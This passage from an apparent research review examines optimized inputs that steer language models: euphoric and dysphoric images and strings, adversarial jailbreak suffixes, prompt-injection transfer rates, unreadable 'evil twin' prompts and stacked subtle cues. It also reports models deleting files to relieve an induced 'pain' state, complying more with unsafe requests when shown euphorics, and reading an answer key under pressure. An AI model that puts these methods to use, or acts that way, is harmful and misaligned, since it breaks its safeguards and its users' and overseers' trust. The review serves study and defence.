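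Blumer and colleagues then measured how consistently the model ranked items under each wording. They looked for the order that the fewest comparisons contradicted, then counted the contradictions that remained. For numbers, only 0.2 per cent of comparisons contradicted the order when the question was which to "put first", but a third did when it was which the model would "personally fancy". The "put first" question produced the most consistent answers, and the model could settle it by sorting the numbers. Consistency therefore doesn't prove a preference, because even perfectly consistent choices may come from a rule unrelated to how much the model favours either option.

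When the answers to all 50 wordings were combined by vote, only 7 per cent of comparisons between names contradicted the best ranking, compared with 10 to 28 per cent for almost every individual wording. So the models did have a fairly stable order of preference among names, but any single wording measured it badly. For numbers, 17 per cent of comparisons still contradicted the best ranking after the vote.

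The effect of wording also varied by model. Wording accounted for 19.5 per cent of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between numbers and 3.6 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash's, which was too little to distinguish from chance. These are small models making choices with no right answer, where wording can have the most influence, so the results probably overstate how easily wording would change a larger model's choice about something important.

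The effects of an option's features also roughly added together, much as the effects of sign stimuli do for gull chicks. Blumer and colleagues fitted a model in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of winning, then tested it on new pairs that differed in one feature and were matched as closely as possible on the others. Its predicted win rates were off by an average of 5 percentage points for numbers and 8 for names. Someone naming a product could therefore improve its chances by combining several features that each help a little, without access to the language model's weights.

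### Trading points for pleasure or pain

A model gives up nothing by preferring one baby name to another. An input can lure an agent from its task only if the agent prefers it to the task, and a few experiments have tested whether any input is that attractive.

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models to win as many points as possible in a simple game. They told the models in one version that the highest-scoring option carried a pain penalty, and in another that a lower-scoring option came with a pleasure reward. They also varied the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure. Both existed only as words in the prompt, so the game tested whether such words could lead models to give up points despite the instruction.

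Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one trade-off in which most responses gave up points once the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B's choices varied somewhat with the intensity of both. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at any intensity but tended to keep choosing points however much pleasure was offered, so an attacker would have done better to threaten them with pain than to offer them pleasure.

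All of these models are now old, and later studies do not settle how general the effect was. *Utility Engineering* offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum up to 60 months later. For GPT-4o, the value of money fell along a smooth curve as the delay grew, steeply at first and then more slowly, as it does for people. The main analysis excluded models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

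Models' choices were less consistent when the stakes were specific to AI. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off, including shutdown, deletion, reduced computing power and time for leisure. In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off, the intensity of the scenario had a statistically significant relationship with the model's choices, and in 15 the model switched from one option to the other within the range tested. Only 5 met the study's standard for a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

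A model that makes no trade-off may be following a fixed rule, such as always accepting shutdown, or answering without regard to the stakes. In either case, an attacker could not change its choice by raising the offer. If a model does have a threshold, an attacker who can write anything into a web page can state an intensity high enough to cross it. The few consistent trade-offs are therefore a greater concern than the many erratic ones, at least for an agent that believes such statements.

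### When "hijack" means more than "confuse"

Whether a preference survives a change of wording depends largely on the gap between the two options. Suppose two pairs of options each have a combined spread of 1, and a rewording reduces the difference between the means by 0.5. If the favoured option led by 0.2, its win rate falls from 58 to 38 per cent and the preference reverses. If it led by 2, its win rate falls only from 98 to 93 per cent. A careless choice of words could therefore reverse the narrow preference without any attacker, but reversing the wide one would take an input with an unusually large effect.

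Wide preference gaps are most plausible between very different kinds of content, such as creative work and jailbreak attempts, or good news for the world and a catastrophe. The evidence comes from repeated choices with the options presented in both orders. For conversations, ratings and models' use of the option to leave also partly support these preferences. If models chose an optimized input over the best ordinary content in this range, it would be fair to call that a hijack, whatever the origin of the preference.

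Models also consistently favor recent names and higher numbers, but these effects are small enough that rewording the question can outweigh them. A seller could use them to gain an edge when options are otherwise close, which could be worth money across many purchases, but could not use them to control an agent with a clear reason to choose something else. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country and the models' cultural attitudes are weaker still, since adding a neutral option or reversing the scale is enough to change them. Steering those answers would show that the model is suggestible, but not that it had a preference to take over.

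An experimenter can check which has happened by leaving the optimized input in view and asking the agent to choose between the ordinary options. If the agent still ranks the Anchor above the Bell and the Bell above the Crown, but picks the optimized listing over all three whichever option comes first and under many wordings, it ranks that listing highest and its other preferences are intact. If its choices between the ordinary hotels have moved towards 50 per cent, the input has probably disrupted its ability to choose.

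## Inputs optimized to be preferred: the euphorics experiments

Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them happier. They also searched for inputs that a model would choose over almost anything else, which they called euphorics and sometimes "AI drugs". They ran the same search in reverse to find dysphorics, inputs that a model ranks below almost everything. The search for euphorics is the most direct attempt so far to build a superstimulus for a language model.

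The search used only forced choices. Ren told Gioino that its objective amounted to "what do you prefer, A or B". Nobody specified what a pleasant input should look like, so the results depend on the target model's choices.

### Text, images and soft prompts

For text, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a generator model, rewarding it when the target model chose its strings over other options. The Center for AI Safety has published a string produced this way for Qwen 2.5 72B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The 60-word string reads like a greetings card. It lists eight pleasant details, including sunlight through leaves, children's laughter and just-baked bread, then thirteen words and phrases such as "safe", "loved" and "enough".

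This string would seem odd to a person only because it has so much in it. Like the gull chicks' red rod, it combines many features that probably each help a little.

Images gave the search far more values to adjust, nearly 200,000. Ren and colleagues started from random noise and repeatedly changed all the values in the direction that made the model more likely to choose the image, a procedure called gradient ascent. They ran it for 500 steps, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper. On Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a related model that also accepts images, the image's fitted utility rose from about −2 to about +4.5. It passed the best natural image's utility after only about 75 steps.

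The finished images still look like coloured static to a person, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a lush garden. If the first and last images in a search each had a spread of 1, the model would choose the last in all but about two of every million comparisons, so these models do not just like static in general.

The utility may have levelled off near +4.5 because the model's preference has a ceiling. Alternatively, the search may have stopped improving because forced choices provide little information once an image wins nearly all of them.

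The researchers also made euphoric soft prompts, which consist of vectors instead of words. These are less useful to an outside attacker, because someone who can feed vectors directly into a model usually controls the computer it runs on and has easier ways to change the model's behavior.

### Effects that nobody optimized for

In one test, a model ranked 644 text descriptions and 30 images together. The euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including those of a cure for cancer and an end to world hunger. The dysphoric images ranked below 99 per cent of the descriptions, including one of an asteroid destroying the Earth.

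The search selected inputs for winning choices, so these ranks show little more than that the search worked. Changes in other measures are more informative. When models rated their happiness from 1 to 7, euphoric images raised the average from 5.3, just above "slightly happy", to 6.5, midway between "moderately happy" and "very happy". Their answers to open questions also became more positive. Gioino adds that models shown a euphoric image were less likely to end a conversation when they had the option.

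The images also changed how models responded to other material. The Center for AI Safety's AI Wellbeing Index measures the share of 500 fixed, realistic conversations that draw no confidently negative response from a model. With euphoric images, the index rose from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent.

Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, conversation and instruction following did not meaningfully change. This is evidence against the images simply scrambling the model's processing, which should also make it worse at mathematics. But it does not fully distinguish hijacking from confusion, because a model could stay good at mathematics while losing the ability to tell a good hotel from a bad one.

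*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) proposes tests for whether a model is in a welfare-like state, one that affects its behaviour somewhat as a good or bad mood affects a person's. Several measures of the state should agree, and the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that induced it. Euphoric images do well on the first test, since choices, ratings and the tone of open-ended answers moved together.

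Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they all concern how pleasant something is. An input that led the model to write as a cheerful character would raise its ratings, make its answers more positive and perhaps also make the model choose that input over others. Williams notes that asking which experience made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy, and that the question may prompt the model to play a character that can. The happiness ratings have the same weakness, but a test in which the model picks between unlabelled options does not.

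The index rose even though the conversations were the same and only the image was new, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use such scores to monitor models. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that making a model appear happier without changing its underlying state could be worse than doing nothing, because the risk of misbehaviour would remain but developers would lose the outward signs that help them notice it. An attacker could exploit the same effect to keep a model in an abusive conversation that it would otherwise have ended.

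### A hundred rounds of choosing

A model gives up nothing by rating an input highly, and the rating need not affect what it does next. Ren and colleagues therefore gave models four options that looked alike. Each led to a different kind of image: euphoric, good natural, poor natural or dysphoric. The model saw an image only after choosing, so it had to learn by trial and error what each option led to. It had to try every option once in the first four rounds and then chose freely.

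| Model | Share of 100 rounds in which it chose the euphoric option |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25 per cent |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61 per cent |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78 per cent |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82 per cent |

All three models strongly favoured the euphoric option over good natural images, though none reached the 97 per cent that a model would have scored by returning to it in every free round. Good natural images are a much fairer comparison than the painted card that Ross-Smith's gull chicks saw.

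This test is the study's best evidence that the images affect what models do as well as how they rate things. It goes further than the test in which models could only end conversations, because here a model could seek more of a good image and received no other reward for doing so.

The position of the options could still distort a test like this. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a rerun of an experiment in which researchers added a "pain" vector to a model's internal activations, then offered it relief if it pressed a button that also deleted files. The model pressed the button in 67.3 per cent of trials when the relief option came first in the description, and in 9.4 per cent when it came second. When the button deleted photographs, the figures were 92.1 and 15.8 per cent. A model in the four-option test might likewise favour, for example, the first option whatever images it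 led to, so the result is only convincing if the euphoric option's position varies between runs.

Habit is another possible cause. A model that can read a record of its own choices may continue whatever pattern it has begun, so a run of 100 rounds is much weaker evidence than 100 separate trials. But habit alone doesn't explain why all three models settled on the same kind of image. If each had settled on an option at random, the chance of all three settling on the euphoric one would have been 1 in 64.

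The result does not justify the Center for AI Safety's term "addiction-like behavior" or Gioino's description of human-like levels of addiction. Addicts keep taking a drug even when they lose their health, money or work because of it. The models in this test had no other task to neglect and nothing to lose, so their repeated choice of the euphoric option shows only that they preferred it. A closer test would give that option a drawback, for instance by making the model fall behind on a job each time it chose the image. Researchers could increase the drawback until the model stopped choosing the image, much as Keeling and colleagues varied the intensity of the pain they described.

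The average over 100 rounds also can't show whether the attraction lasted. A model that chose the euphoric option in nearly every early round and less often later could get the same score as one that took a while to find it and then chose it every time. Each option also drew on a pool of images, so even if a model's preference for one image faded, it could have kept choosing the option for the others.

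### Offering euphorics in return for unsafe answers

An attacker would care more about whether a euphoric can make a model do something it would otherwise refuse. Ren and colleagues gave models unsafe requests, with euphoric images as a reward, dysphoric images as a threat or neutral images as a control. Models complied most often when the images were euphoric and least often when they were dysphoric. The effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases less than 5, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*. Gioino's article mentions the increase in compliance but not how small it was.

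The paper suggests that safety training still takes priority over the model's preferences. Its results are consistent with this, since the same kind of image that ranked above nearly every description had only a small effect when it competed with a trained refusal. A model's top-ranked option is therefore a poor guide to how much the model will give up to get it.

A small increase in compliance can still help an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a model complies with a request 2 per cent of the time, a euphoric raises this to 7 per cent, and each attempt is independent. The attacker then needs about 14 attempts on average instead of 50. If the model already complied half the time, the same five-point increase would make almost no difference. A defender therefore needs to know how often the model complied without the euphoric and how many attempts the system allows.

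Threatening the models with dysphoric images lowered compliance, which suggests that the images were not really working as incentives. If the models were weighing what they would gain or lose by complying, the threat should have raised compliance, as the promise of pleasant images did. A simpler explanation is that the images set the tone of the response, with pleasant ones making the model more agreeable and unpleasant ones making it more inclined to refuse. In that case, an attacker would gain as much by just showing the image as by promising it.

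Ordinary messages can affect behaviour more than euphorics do. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The model and the type of misbehaviour were different, so this figure is not directly comparable with the one for euphorics, but someone who wants an agent to break rules may not need to start with a euphoric.

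### What it means to beat "cancer is cured"

The Center for AI Safety reports that models prefer euphoric strings about things like a cosy afternoon over curing cancer, and counts this among the models' "alien preferences". It also reports that models chose a euphoric string over saving a human life, though only in what it calls contrived settings.

But the model only reads two passages and outputs a letter; it doesn't decide whether anyone dies. The passages also differ in more than the events they describe. The published euphoric is 60 words of first-person sensory detail, while "Cancer is cured" is three words with no detail. The model may be choosing the richer writing, or the passage with more words associated with happiness.

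An experimenter could swap the styles to test whether a model compares the events or the sentences that describe them. One pair would set a vivid 60-word account of the day that doctors cured cancer against the plain sentence "I have a pleasant afternoon". The other would set a vivid account of the afternoon against a plain statement of the cure. A model that compares events should choose the cure in both pairs, while one that compares sentences should choose the vivid passage in both.

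A model's answer to "Which made you happier?" is also weak evidence about how it would answer "Which would you bring about?" For example, a person could truthfully say that a perfect afternoon with friends made them happier than reading about a medical breakthrough, and still give up every such afternoon to bring the breakthrough about.

The literal reading is even weaker for images. A picture that looks like static to people doesn't depict an event that could be better or worse than curing cancer, even if the model describes it as kittens. When the model ranks the picture above the sentence about curing cancer, we learn that it responds very strongly to the picture, but very little about how it values a cure.

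The distinction between preferring a sentence and preferring the event it describes is less reassuring when an agent knows its options only from descriptions. An AI agent that books travel reads hotel listings but cannot visit the hotels, so a seller can profit from its preference for certain sentences whether or not it has preferences about the events they describe. The agent also has prices, locations and its user's instructions, which the ranking test left out, so the euphoric's lead in that test probably overstates how much it could influence a real booking.

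### Preference or instruction

An optimized string could also win by telling the model to choose it or by claiming to be better than the alternatives. The search selects only for winning, so it doesn't filter out such strings. The published euphoric contains no request and no comparison with anything else, so it probably wins on its content.

By contrast, the dysphoric string that the Center for AI Safety published for another open model, Llama 3.3 70B, contains pleas for the reader to stop and a claim that the string is the model's actual existence and "infinitely worse than nonexistence". A model that took this claim at face value would rank the string last, as it might rank a hotel first because the listing called it the best in the world. The string's low rank is therefore poor evidence that the model had an aversion before it read the claim.

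An image of static could act on the model like the instruction "choose this option", and nobody could tell by looking at it. That would explain why the image wins forced choices, but not why happiness ratings also rose. A more direct check would be to ask the model which option it likes less. If it still picked the image, the image would be controlling the model's answer rather than its preference.

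It is harder to rule out that an image acts like the instruction "be delighted". Such an image would raise the ratings, make the open answers more positive and pass the reversed question. The four-option test is some evidence against this, since a delighted model has no obvious reason to return to one option unless it connects the delight with that option. But behaviour may never fully distinguish a model that likes an image from one that the image has induced to act as if it does, and for many attacks the distinction would not matter.

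### Images that work on only one model

A euphoric image optimized for one model has little or no effect on another, which is perhaps the study's most important result for security. This is somewhat surprising, since adversarial images often transfer between classifiers and more capable models have more similar utilities.

Models can have similar utilities even if optimized images don't transfer between them, because they may share preferences but process pixels differently. Two models may both favour pictures of baby pandas, yet a particular pattern of static may register as pandas in only one of them. An image that works on one Qwen model and fails on others therefore looks more like an exploit of that model's vision than a stimulus that models in general find irresistible. Tinbergen's red rod, by contrast, worked on many gull chicks.

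The result rules out the easiest attack on a closed model, which is to optimize an image on a downloaded model and reuse it. It doesn't protect a company that runs an open model, because an attacker can download the same weights and optimize against them. A company that adapts an open model might be safer, depending on how much the adaptation changes the model's response to images. The result also covers only images optimized for a single model, and doesn't show whether optimizing against several models at once would produce images that work more widely.

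There is more reason to expect text to transfer, because the published euphoric consists of ordinary phrases about bread, tea and sunlight, which any capable model interprets in much the same way. The search that produced it also uses the target's choices, which anyone who can query the model can see. An attacker without the weights could in principle run the search directly on a closed model, and the main obstacles would be the cost of the queries and the risk of detection.

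The published strings are easy to reuse. A forum post, *AI emotions and aligned behavior*, uses both the euphoric and the dysphoric string to try to nudge models' decisions. But a person can read a string that works through its plain meaning, and a filter can remove it. Such a string is also much less able than an image to produce an extreme response. An attacker therefore has to choose between images, which have strong effects but only on one model, and text, which probably works on more models but less strongly.

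### Dysphorics and the case for restraint

The dysphoric images affected models at least as visibly as the euphoric ones. Gioino reports that after seeing one, a model described the future in a single word, "grim", and wrote a haiku about chaos and rebellion. The share of confidently negative experiences nearly tripled. According to the Center for AI Safety, some models preferred large-scale nuclear war to exposure to a dysphoric, although that comparison has the same problem as the one with curing cancer.

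An attacker could use such inputs to drive an agent away. Models more often end conversations that they rate badly, so a dysphoric on a web page might make an agent abandon the page or the whole task. This wouldn't require the model to obey an instruction. For example, a seller could benefit if shopping agents avoided a rival's listing.

Ren and colleagues urge caution for a different reason, which is that the models might be able to suffer. They made some dysphoric images to check their measures, but they advise against more such work without strong support from the research community, and against scaling it up by default. Ren told Gioino that reversing the training objective is enough to produce images that seem to make a model miserable, and that researchers should as a rule not do it. He considered it deeply uncertain whether models are conscious, but thought that making such images would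 be quite wrong if they were. The paper says that the practice could amount to torture, and recommends offsetting the harm to one copy of a model by giving benefits to another.

Ren's remark also shows why restraint is hard to enforce. Euphorics and dysphorics come from the same procedure with its objective reversed, so a published method for making models happier can also be used to make them miserable. Restraint also hinders replication, since other groups can't confirm the dysphoric results without making more dysphorics.

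*The Poison Is the Medicine*, a blog post, is the closest thing to an independent replication. It looked for signs of wellbeing in models' internal activations before any text appeared, then trained a small model to write prompts that pushed other models towards anxiety and helplessness. This supports the general claim that a search can find text that shifts such states. It doesn't replicate the euphorics, because the search optimized internal measurements rather than choices, and only towards negative states. The post also tested a defence by training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 200 examples of calm responses to such prompts. The model produced fewer harmful outputs afterwards.

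If people increasingly have AI models build their experiments, restraint may depend partly on what those models agree to build. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked five models to code several experiments that might harm another model, including a search for dysphorics. They counted a model as declining if it refused outright, or if it removed the harmful core of the experiment and told the user. In a comparison request, a user asked for a set of impossible tasks that would push a model into apparent distress, and said they were just curious and it wasn't for research.

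| Model asked to build the experiment | Declined to build the dysphorics search | Declined to build the impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 per cent | 51 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Kimi K3 | 3 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 per cent | 10 per cent |

Every model built the dysphorics search most of the time, and two always did. Kimi K3 declined more than half of the requests for impossible tasks but almost none of those for dysphorics, which Ren and colleagues consider an extreme harm. This is possibly because the impossible tasks came with an openly frivolous motive, while the search for dysphorics looks like a technical optimization problem.

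The models that did not decline sometimes added protections. GPT-5.5 often added a filter that rejected abusive text, but it usually said this was to keep the search on topic rather than to protect the target. In one case it wrote scripts that would not run until the user acknowledged the risk. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to build a dysphorics search against a model from its own family, remarked that it had "some skin in this". Across four of the experiments, including the dysphorics search, it voiced more concern when the target was a larger model.

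Cassel and colleagues normally used Claude Fable 5.1 to judge whether a model had refused, but its safety classifier blocked about a third of the material from the dysphorics experiment. For those cases they used Claude Opus 4.8, which sometimes had to judge its own outputs. The two judges agreed on about 95 per cent of decisions overall, so the substitution is unlikely to have changed the ranking much.

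Cassel and colleagues think that refusing to build dysphorics does little harm to safety research, because the results do not seem especially relevant to safety. They may be underestimating that relevance. A developer who wants to know whether an agent would abandon its work when it meets an input of this kind needs an input to test it with, and the mildest one sufficient for the test would be preferable to the most extreme one a search can find.

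## Adversarial suffixes and stacked cues that control an answer

A model's preference for a euphoric helps an attacker only if it changes something else the model does. Most attackers want a particular answer, and they can search for an input that produces it without checking whether the model prefers that input.

### Suffixes that override refusals

An adversarial suffix is an optimized string that someone adds to a request to change how the model responds. Its best-known use is jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. According to *SALSA* (2026), Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that a computer search could find suffixes that worked on many requests and several models. *SALSA* also reports newer suffixes that do the same.

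Suffixes vary widely in how well they transfer between models. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes optimized on three base models stopped working altogether on lightly fine-tuned versions of the same models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested transfer to much larger models in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. They optimized strings on the small model Qwen3-4B to make it follow the hidden instruction, then tried them on seven other models.

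| Model | Success, string optimized for one task | Success, string optimized for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 per cent | 47.5 per cent |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 per cent | 36.0 per cent |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 per cent | 29.6 per cent |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 per cent | 22.3 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 per cent | under 2 per cent |

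The source model's figures are high because the researchers kept only tasks on which a string had already worked. The drop outside the Qwen family fits the prediction that optimized inputs transfer best between models with similar training. *Snare*'s result does not, because a lightly fine-tuned model is about as similar to the original as a model can be. Perhaps a suffix that barely works on one model fails after any small change, while one optimized on many tasks works by a wider margin. Consistent with this, the strings optimized on many tasks lost less of their effect on Qwen3-32B than the strings optimized on one task. Ball and Hasrati (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, also found that suffixes transfer better when they push a model's internal state further from refusal.

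An attacker can succeed with readable text and without access to the model's weights. Hofer and colleagues had another language model write readable attacks, which succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1 per cent for the optimized gibberish strings. The search for those strings did no worse when random guesses replaced gradients in choosing which token to change. Access to weights may therefore matter much less for text than for images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel at once.

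### How well models resist in 2026

Models now vary too much in their resistance to jailbreaks to generalize about. In a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the messages got past a model's safeguards. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 messages on average to get past the safeguards of the first model and about nine for the second.

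The company also runs its own tests using requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4 and 2.9 per cent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 4 Neon.

The cost of jailbreaking a model varies just as widely. The research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. In another FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open model, failed in at least 98 per cent of attempts in every area tested.

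Developers can make attacks harder, but nobody has shown that they can rule them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said in December 2025 that the institute's testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, although one model took 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. These findings cover all kinds of jailbreaks, so they give only a rough idea of how well the same models would resist an optimized suffix. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) adds that safety training improves a model's resistance more for some kinds of harmful request than for others.

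### Unreadable twins of ordinary prompts

Researchers can also search for a string that makes a model behave exactly as it would with a normal prompt. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) calls such strings evil twins because they work like the original prompt but look like nonsense to a person.

The researchers took 100 ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how stars form, and had the model Vicuna 7B write 100 answers to each. They then searched for a different prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured the distance between an original prompt *p*\* and a candidate *p* as

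*D* = average of [ln *P*(*d* | *p*\*) − ln *P*(*d* | *p*)]

where *d* is an answer that the model wrote to the original prompt. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only if both prompts lead to the same answers with the same probabilities.

For the prompt about stars, the twin had a distance of 4.4. The researchers also showed GPT-4 the same answers and asked it to guess the prompt. It guessed a sensible English question, which had a distance of 16.3. A typical answer was therefore about 80 times less probable under the twin than under the original, and 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's question. The ratios are this large because small differences at each token multiply over a long answer. The best version of the search started from GPT-4's guess and beat it on about nine prompts in ten. The search had an advantage because it worked directly on the distance,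 while GPT-4 made a single guess.

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins to 14 models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro earned the top grade for 75 twins, compared with 71 for Vicuna 7B itself, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku.

One possible reason for this is that some twins keep the most important words. The twin of a question about two ways to aerate soil still contains "aerate soil" and something close to "ways", so a capable model could guess the rest. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites an earlier finding that the most transferable machine-made prompts contain more English words.

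The remaining noise matters too, since replacing tokens at random harmed the twins more than it harmed ordinary prompts. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) gives further evidence that models can extract meaning from noisy text. Models fine-tuned on garbled instructions performed about as well as models fine-tuned on the readable originals.

An attacker could use a twin to get a request past a human reviewer or a keyword filter. But a twin gives no more control than the prompt it copies, so a model that refuses the original should usually refuse a good twin too.

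### Harmless details that add up

Text can also control an answer without looking strange or containing a request. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) combined many irrelevant details, each with a small effect on a model's answer, until together they almost determined it.

The method starts with a template, a prompt with slots that can be filled in different ways. One template asks the model to consider ten animals, each chosen from a list of 200, before it answers a question. A second tells a 20-sentence story about a woman on a morning walk, with ten possible wordings for each sentence. A third keeps the story's wording fixed and varies its typos, and a fourth varies the values in a block of technical metadata. The researchers paired each template with three questions: whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater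 ones, and whether the model is conscious. They tested the resulting 12 settings on 16 models.

For each model and setting, they filled the slots at random 12,000 times and recorded the log-odds of the two possible answers. They then fitted a formula in which every filling of every slot adds a fixed amount:

log-odds ≈ *β*₀ + *β*₁(*s*₁) + *β*₂(*s*₂) + … + *β*<sub>*L*</sub>(*s*<sub>*L*</sub>)

Here *s*₁ is whatever fills the first slot, *β*₁(*s*₁) is its estimated effect there, *β*₀ is the starting point and *L* is the number of slots. For the animal lists, 12,000 measurements yield 2,000 effects, one for each animal in each position. Those effects predict the answer for any of the roughly 10²³ possible lists.

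The researchers tested the formula on fillings they had not used to fit it. It explained about 75 per cent of the variance in log-odds in the median case, and between 54 and 93 per cent for nine in ten combinations of model and setting. It did worst on typos and best on metadata.

To control an answer, the researchers predicted a score for different ways of filling the prompt's ten slots, tested the 100 with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest, and kept the most extreme at each end. One list of animals made Qwen2.5-14B answer "7" and another made it answer "5", each with probability 0.993. Between the two lists, the log-odds of answering "7" rather than "5" shift from about +5 to −5. If all ten slots contributed equally, swapping one animal would change the log-odds by about one, which would move an even split only to 73 per cent.

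Rewording a story had an even larger effect, although every version described the same walk and had nothing to do with the question about harm. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" 6 per cent of the time after a plain six-sentence version, 99.93 per cent of the time after one set of rewordings, and about once in four million times after another.

As with small changes to an image, the effects of random details mostly cancel out, but the effects of details chosen to push the same way add up. On average, the gap between the two extreme prompts was about ten times the standard deviation among random ones. If random prompts follow a normal curve and the extremes are equally far from its centre, a random prompt would be at least as extreme as a given one of them about once in 3.5 million tries. Ordinary users would almost never write such a prompt, but an attacker can calculate one from a few thousand measurements.

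Boix-Adsera and Tessler call the cues subliminal, which fits the typos better than some of the others. When the question was 5 or 7, a metadata field that set the priority to 5 accounted for much of the effect for some models, and that field simply puts one of the answers in the prompt. The animals also have associations that make sense, even though they should not affect the answer. The list that led Qwen2.5-32B to approve of causing harm included wasps, vipers, vultures and locusts, while the opposite list had penguins, a snow leopard and a red panda. Lists that led models to answer that they were conscious tended to include chimpanzees, dolphins and whales.

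### Comparison with the gull chick

The formula closely resembles heterogeneous summation, the rule that Ross-Smith tested on gull chicks. The evidence for language models is much stronger because it comes from thousands of prompts per setting, while the gull study used six objects and 22 chicks.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also measured how far the effects depart from simple addition. They gave each of ten slots a choice of two animals, tested all 1,024 possible lists, and repeated this with 16 sets of animals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the effects of single animals accounted for 87.3 per cent of the variance, and adding the effects of pairs raised this to 96.8 per cent.

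The chicks' responses were no longer additive once they neared a ceiling. A model's probability of giving an answer also has a ceiling, at 100 per cent, but its log-odds do not, which is partly why the formula still works at the extremes. The formula worked less well when the researchers repeated an animal within a list, which never happened in the lists used to fit it.

Stripes accounted for most of the rod's advantage with the chicks, whereas in the example with wasps and penguins the effect was spread across almost all ten slots. That makes stacked cues harder to spot, because removing any one of them changes little.

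### Reasoning models and transfer

Irrelevant details, such as a list of animals, also swayed the answers of models that reason before answering. Because these models write out their working first, Boix-Adsera and Tessler could not read the log-odds directly, so they estimated each detail's effect from thousands of sampled answers. They then tested each winning prompt on 100 new answers, so that lucky results during selection would not inflate its measured strength.

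| Model | What varied | Answer measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | It is conscious | 0 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | 5, not 7 | 1 per cent | 99 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typos | Right to cause one harm to prevent five | 31 per cent | 87 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Not right to cause one harm to prevent five | 8 per cent | 76 per cent |

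The researchers hand-picked these cases. They first checked how models answered with random cues, then chose settings for the closed models in which the answer was not already close to certain. The table therefore shows that irrelevant details can determine a model's answer when it is uncertain, but not that they can reverse an answer the model gives almost every time. Even among the models that answer without reasoning, some log-odds changed a lot without changing the most likely answer.

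If ten animals can switch Claude Sonnet 5 from always denying that it is conscious to always affirming it, models' ratings of their own happiness in the euphorics experiments could be just as sensitive to irrelevant text.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested transfer among the 16 models that answered without reasoning. For most pairs of models, the two extreme prompts found on one also pushed the other in the expected directions, especially when both models came from the same family. Transfer was significantly better than chance for animal lists and for some rewordings and metadata, but not for typos. Cues with a recognizable meaning are most likely to have similar effects on different models.

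This standard is lenient, however, because a pair of prompts passes if the target's log-odds are even slightly higher after one than after the other. Half of all pairs would pass by chance. An attacker who needs to change the answer would do better to measure the target directly. Finding the lists for Claude Sonnet 5 took only 2,500 sampled answers, and each query was an innocuous question about animals.

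### Images that slant a response

In *Phi* (short for Preference Hijacking), Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) optimized images to change the opinions expressed by multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They had the weights of three open models. For each topic, they collected questions, each with one answer that had the slant they wanted and one that had the opposite slant. They then adjusted a picture's pixels to make the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely, keeping the changes small enough that the picture looked much the same.

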